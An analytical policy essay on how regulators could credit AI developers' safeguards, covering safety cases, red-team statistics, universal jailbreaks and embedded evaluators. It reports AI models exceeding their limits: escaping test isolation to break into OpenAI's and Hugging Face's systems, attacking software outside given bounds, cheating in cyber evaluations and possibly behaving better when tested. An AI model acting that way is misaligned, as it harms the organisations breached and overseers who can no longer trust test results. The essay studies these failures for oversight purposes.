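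Despite these problems, the forecasting record is probably the best long-run basis for credit. Until that record exists, a fixed multiplier is safer, with a lower one for developers that replace their own figures with independent ones. Regulators could start collecting the record before they correct any estimates. In New York, the office that will administer the law may consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It could arguably use that power to ask for numerical estimates and test predictions, but a power over reporting probably would not let it multiply them. The office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks.

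## Proving that an AI safeguard deserves credit

A developer that claims its safeguards stop 99 harmful attempts in 100 has already used that figure in its risk estimate. To earn credit, it has to show that the figure is accurate. The regulator needs to know how often the safeguards in the version the developer sells fail against people trying hard to beat them. Some developers now have good evidence that their safeguards slow attackers down, but that doesn't show that the safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100.

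### A safety case from claim to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition of the term from a British defence standard. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the skill to cause a given harm. Once a model has the skill, the developer must argue that safeguards keep people from using that skill, and this is the argument that could earn credit.

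Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. Their top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. They break this into smaller claims, the main ones listed below, and offer evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of tests of what the model can do |
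| The test requests resemble what those novices would ask | Expert judgement |
| The testers are better at evading safeguards than novices are | The developer hires them for skill, pays them well for success and gives them no shares |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | An argument that models cannot yet fake good behaviour reliably |
| The calculation of risk errs on the side of caution | Expert judgement |
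| The developer will correct any dangerous weakness within a month | The developer's own policy |

The measurement in the middle of the argument comes from a red team, people the developer pays to attack its safeguards. Each member tries to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves them open and adds to each tester's time a separate team's estimate of the delay a ban would have caused.

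The developer then converts this delay into a risk. Clymer and colleagues call the result "uplift", but they mean the harm that the assistant adds, which has nothing to do with the Treasury's percentages. Their formula for the expected yearly harm is

Harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to persist. Safeguards change only p(t), by increasing the time a novice needs to reach the same chance of success. The harm the assistant adds is the result with the assistant minus the result without it.

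To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose ten novices make an attempt each year, and each one who persists long enough has a one-in-ten chance of success. The red team finds that the safeguards delay an attacker by 60 days.

| | Days needed | Novices who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 40 | 20% | 0.20 |
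| Assistant with safeguards | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |

The safeguards cut the successes the assistant adds each year from 0.19 to 0.04, removing about four-fifths of the added risk. But the red team measured only the 60-day delay, and the 5% is a guess about how patient would-be criminals are. If 15% of them would persist for 100 days, the assistant would add 0.14 successes a year, more than three times as many. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Only the delay could earn credit, because the red team measured it.

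The month allowed for corrections is also arbitrary, as they acknowledge. In their simulation, the risk crosses the limit three months after the safeguards collapse, so a month is soon enough. A month would be far too slow for a harm that needs only a few requests or a few days.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the developer tests its safeguards 300 times and they never fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. A single failure would raise the limit by more than half.

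| Independent trials | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.016% |

So 300 clean trials would support the claim that the safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100. This test is demanding, because a developer whose safeguards fail one time in 100 has only a 5% chance of passing. The safeguards would have to fail only about one time in 430 for the developer to have an even chance. The regulator could be a little more lenient by allowing one failure in about 475 trials, which would support the same claim.

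The trials also have to be independent. If the developer writes 30 harmful requests and words each one ten ways, it has 300 results. But if the safeguards treat all ten wordings alike, it has run only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 10%.

### Attackers who keep trying

A failure rate per attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Some eventually find what researchers call a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and can then share it. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a related criticism in November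 2026, arguing that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves over a real conversation.

The natural fix is to count each attacker as one trial and give them a realistic amount of time. Clymer and colleagues count a novice's attempt as serious only if it lasts more than two weeks. Even at two weeks each, 300 testers would need more than 11 years of labour in total, and 30,000 would need more than 1,100 years, so this method is impractical for demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

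The results so far suggest that the rate for skilled attackers is much higher than that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. AISI reported this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. On a strict pass-or-fail test, none of those safeguards would earn credit.

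Safeguards look much better when measured by the time needed to break them. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes through a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. A developer that had predicted this progress should get some credit.

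The credit shouldn't extend to everything else the developer sells. AISI found that the same model was much easier to break outside biology, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were particularly hard to protect. More capable models were not reliably safer either. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI attributes most of the difference to the effort companies put into their defences.

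In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. A regulator that gave all four developers the same credit for having safeguards would have made a serious mistake.

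Two models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, which is good evidence that their safeguards work against attackers with the same methods and budget, but weaker evidence that they work against anyone else. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a figure based on hours of human effort may already be out of date.

### Models that change

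Test results also go out of date when the model improves. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the protected part in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

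Suppose a developer had kept GPT-5.6 Sol inside a similar network for 300 test runs and claimed that its chance of escape was at most 1%. The claim might have been correct for that model, but it would have been worthless for its successor, even though nobody had changed the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a month's grace period would also be of little use.

The test was artificial. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result doesn't show that these models could break into any well-defended company. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and it sees no sign that progress is slowing.

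Changes to the safeguards raise the same problem, even when they are improvements. AISI reports that its tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to fixes. The fixes presumably made the safeguards better, but the earlier trials were run on a system that no longer exists. The developer should rerun them before claiming the improvement, since a fix can fail or introduce a new weakness.

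*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says a safety case must be kept up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. Credit for a safeguard should be kept up to date too. It should lapse when the developer releases a more capable model, changes the safeguards or learns of a new kind of attack, and return after a new test.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a concrete beam, an AI model may behave differently when it is being watched. In September 2026 AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the limits it had been given, in a simulation with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, never completed such an attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but GPT-6 Astra's rate was 29.2%. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently because of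 them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

A model might behave worse in a test than in ordinary use because it can tell that nothing is at stake, or better because it can tell that somebody is checking. Only the second possibility undermines a clean result. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 30 of 300 clean trials provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 10%. In practice the regulator won't know what share of tests the model recognises, so it can't simply adjust the limit.

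Clymer and colleagues set this worry aside in their example, partly because models in May 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour well enough to pass safety testing, and partly because the assistant could not cause large-scale harm on its own. Both assumptions were reasonable at the time, but a developer relying on them now would have to justify them again with evidence about its current model.

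Even without any deception, test results may not hold in the real world. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to conclude much from results beyond the settings of the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which at least shows that a score may not measure what it appears to.

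### Isolation that failed in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several OpenAI models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test and relied on other controls to isolate them from the internet. The models got past those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

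A reviewer who asked for proof that isolation worked would probably have received network diagrams, access rules and a policy, and might well have given full credit for them, because isolation looks like an excellent safeguard on paper. It would have been better to ask for the results of a recent escape attempt by a model as capable as the ones under test.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Missed signs affect the statistics because a trial is clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If a developer detects half of its failures,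 300 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes one claim in the safeguards' favour, that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. That may well be true, but the guardrails were not in place for those tests, and OpenAI made the claim after it knew what they had to catch. It would be more persuasive if the guardrails recognised incidents that their designers had never seen. Even then, the choice of incidents matters, since AISI found in November 2026 that the choice of attacks can make tests of such monitoring misleading.

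Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own cyber tests, because a misconfiguration had left another company's test environment connected to the internet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, and OpenAI may dispute the count or the description.

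These incidents are strong evidence against giving credit for untested isolation. They are much weaker evidence about the filters that stop customers from getting help with weapons, some of which withstood FAR.AI's test the same month. A regulator could withdraw credit for isolation and keep it for the filters. But two leading developers overrated the same kind of safeguard in the same summer, which is a reason to distrust developers' confidence in any safeguard that outsiders have not attacked.

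### Who could check the claims

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. If these evaluators can see the logs, they could find failures that the developer missed or left out and that outside testing cannot catch.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that METR will publish its results. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of the three, Apollo Research, studies whether models work against their developers and will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Another, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests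 of model behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

#### Access

OpenAI's assessors have less freedom than employees do. A safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

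The earlier review of the Hugging Face breach shows how a narrow scope can leave out important events. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had begun in May, so the review did not cover the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warnings. The reviewers also had only six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. The reviewers disclosed these last two limits themselves, although the source here is a critical article, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

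#### Control over what they publish

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is valuable because a regulator could treat the gap as missing evidence and withhold the credit that depended on it.

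In other negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in early October over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. A developer should not get full credit for a report that needed its approval, even if the evaluator was honest.

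Employees need protection too, since they often know where the weak points are. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator.

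#### Money

The least independent arrangement may also be the best funded. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The same day, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should never accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition. Its position resembles that of the consultants who helped British transport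 schemes through their business cases while hoping for the later work.

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits inside the companies | Models, records and some staff, on agreed terms | No stake in the result, but the developer negotiates the scope | The nonprofits themselves, in pilots that Anthropic has discussed |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Has other business with Anthropic | Anthropic |
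| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | Compliance and internal controls | An earlier text of the bill barred pay that depends on the result | Presumably the developer |
| AISI | Some models before release, at times with safeguards off | A government body, but developers cooperate voluntarily | Taxpayers |

AISI's funding creates the fewest conflicts of interest, and it has published unwelcome results, so a regulator should probably rely on AISI or a similar body to test safeguards by attacking them. The regulator would still need somebody inside the company to check the records.

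Whoever evaluates a safeguard should check specific claims about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's individual safety claims and report publicly. This suits a credit scheme well because the regulator could tie each piece of credit to one claim and withdraw that credit if the claim failed.

### What each kind of evidence should earn

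In the checklist below, full credit removes the whole correction to the developer's figure for its safeguards, but keeps the minimum and the corrections to the developer's other figures. None of the 2026 results described above clearly earns full credit, mainly because no developer had stated a failure rate in advance for outsiders to test. The safeguards that held in July probably deserve partial credit for the versions and kinds of misuse that FAR.AI tested.

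| Evidence | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers attack the version on sale, with realistic time and money, and the failure rate is no worse than the developer predicted | Full | It tests the figure that the developer used in its estimate |
| The same result after a new model or a change to the safeguards, once testers have repeated the attacks | Full | The evidence describes the current system |
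| Safeguards hold against outside attackers with a limited budget | Partial | Attackers with more money or newer methods may succeed |
| Experts need many hours to break the safeguards | Partial | The delay is real, but somebody has to guess how many attackers would persist |
| The developer's own red team finds few failures, and an outsider has checked the full records | Partial | The records are reliable, but the developer chose the attacks |
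| The developer has fixed a weakness, and the attack that exposed it no longer works | Partial | Other attacks may work against the repaired version |
| Monitoring would have caught a past incident | Partial, if its designers had not seen that incident | Otherwise they may have fitted it to the known answer |
| High refusal rates on a fixed list of single requests | None | Real attackers rephrase and try again |
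| An isolated environment held a less capable model | None | A stronger model may find a way out |
| Clean results from a model that may have recognised the tests | None, until testers can show that it behaves the same when it does not | Nobody knows how many of the trials count |
| An audit finds that staff followed every procedure | None | The procedures may not work |
| No reported incidents | None | The developer may have missed them, or had a motive not to report them |
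| A policy, a diagram or a promise to test later | None | Nobody has yet tried to defeat the safeguard |
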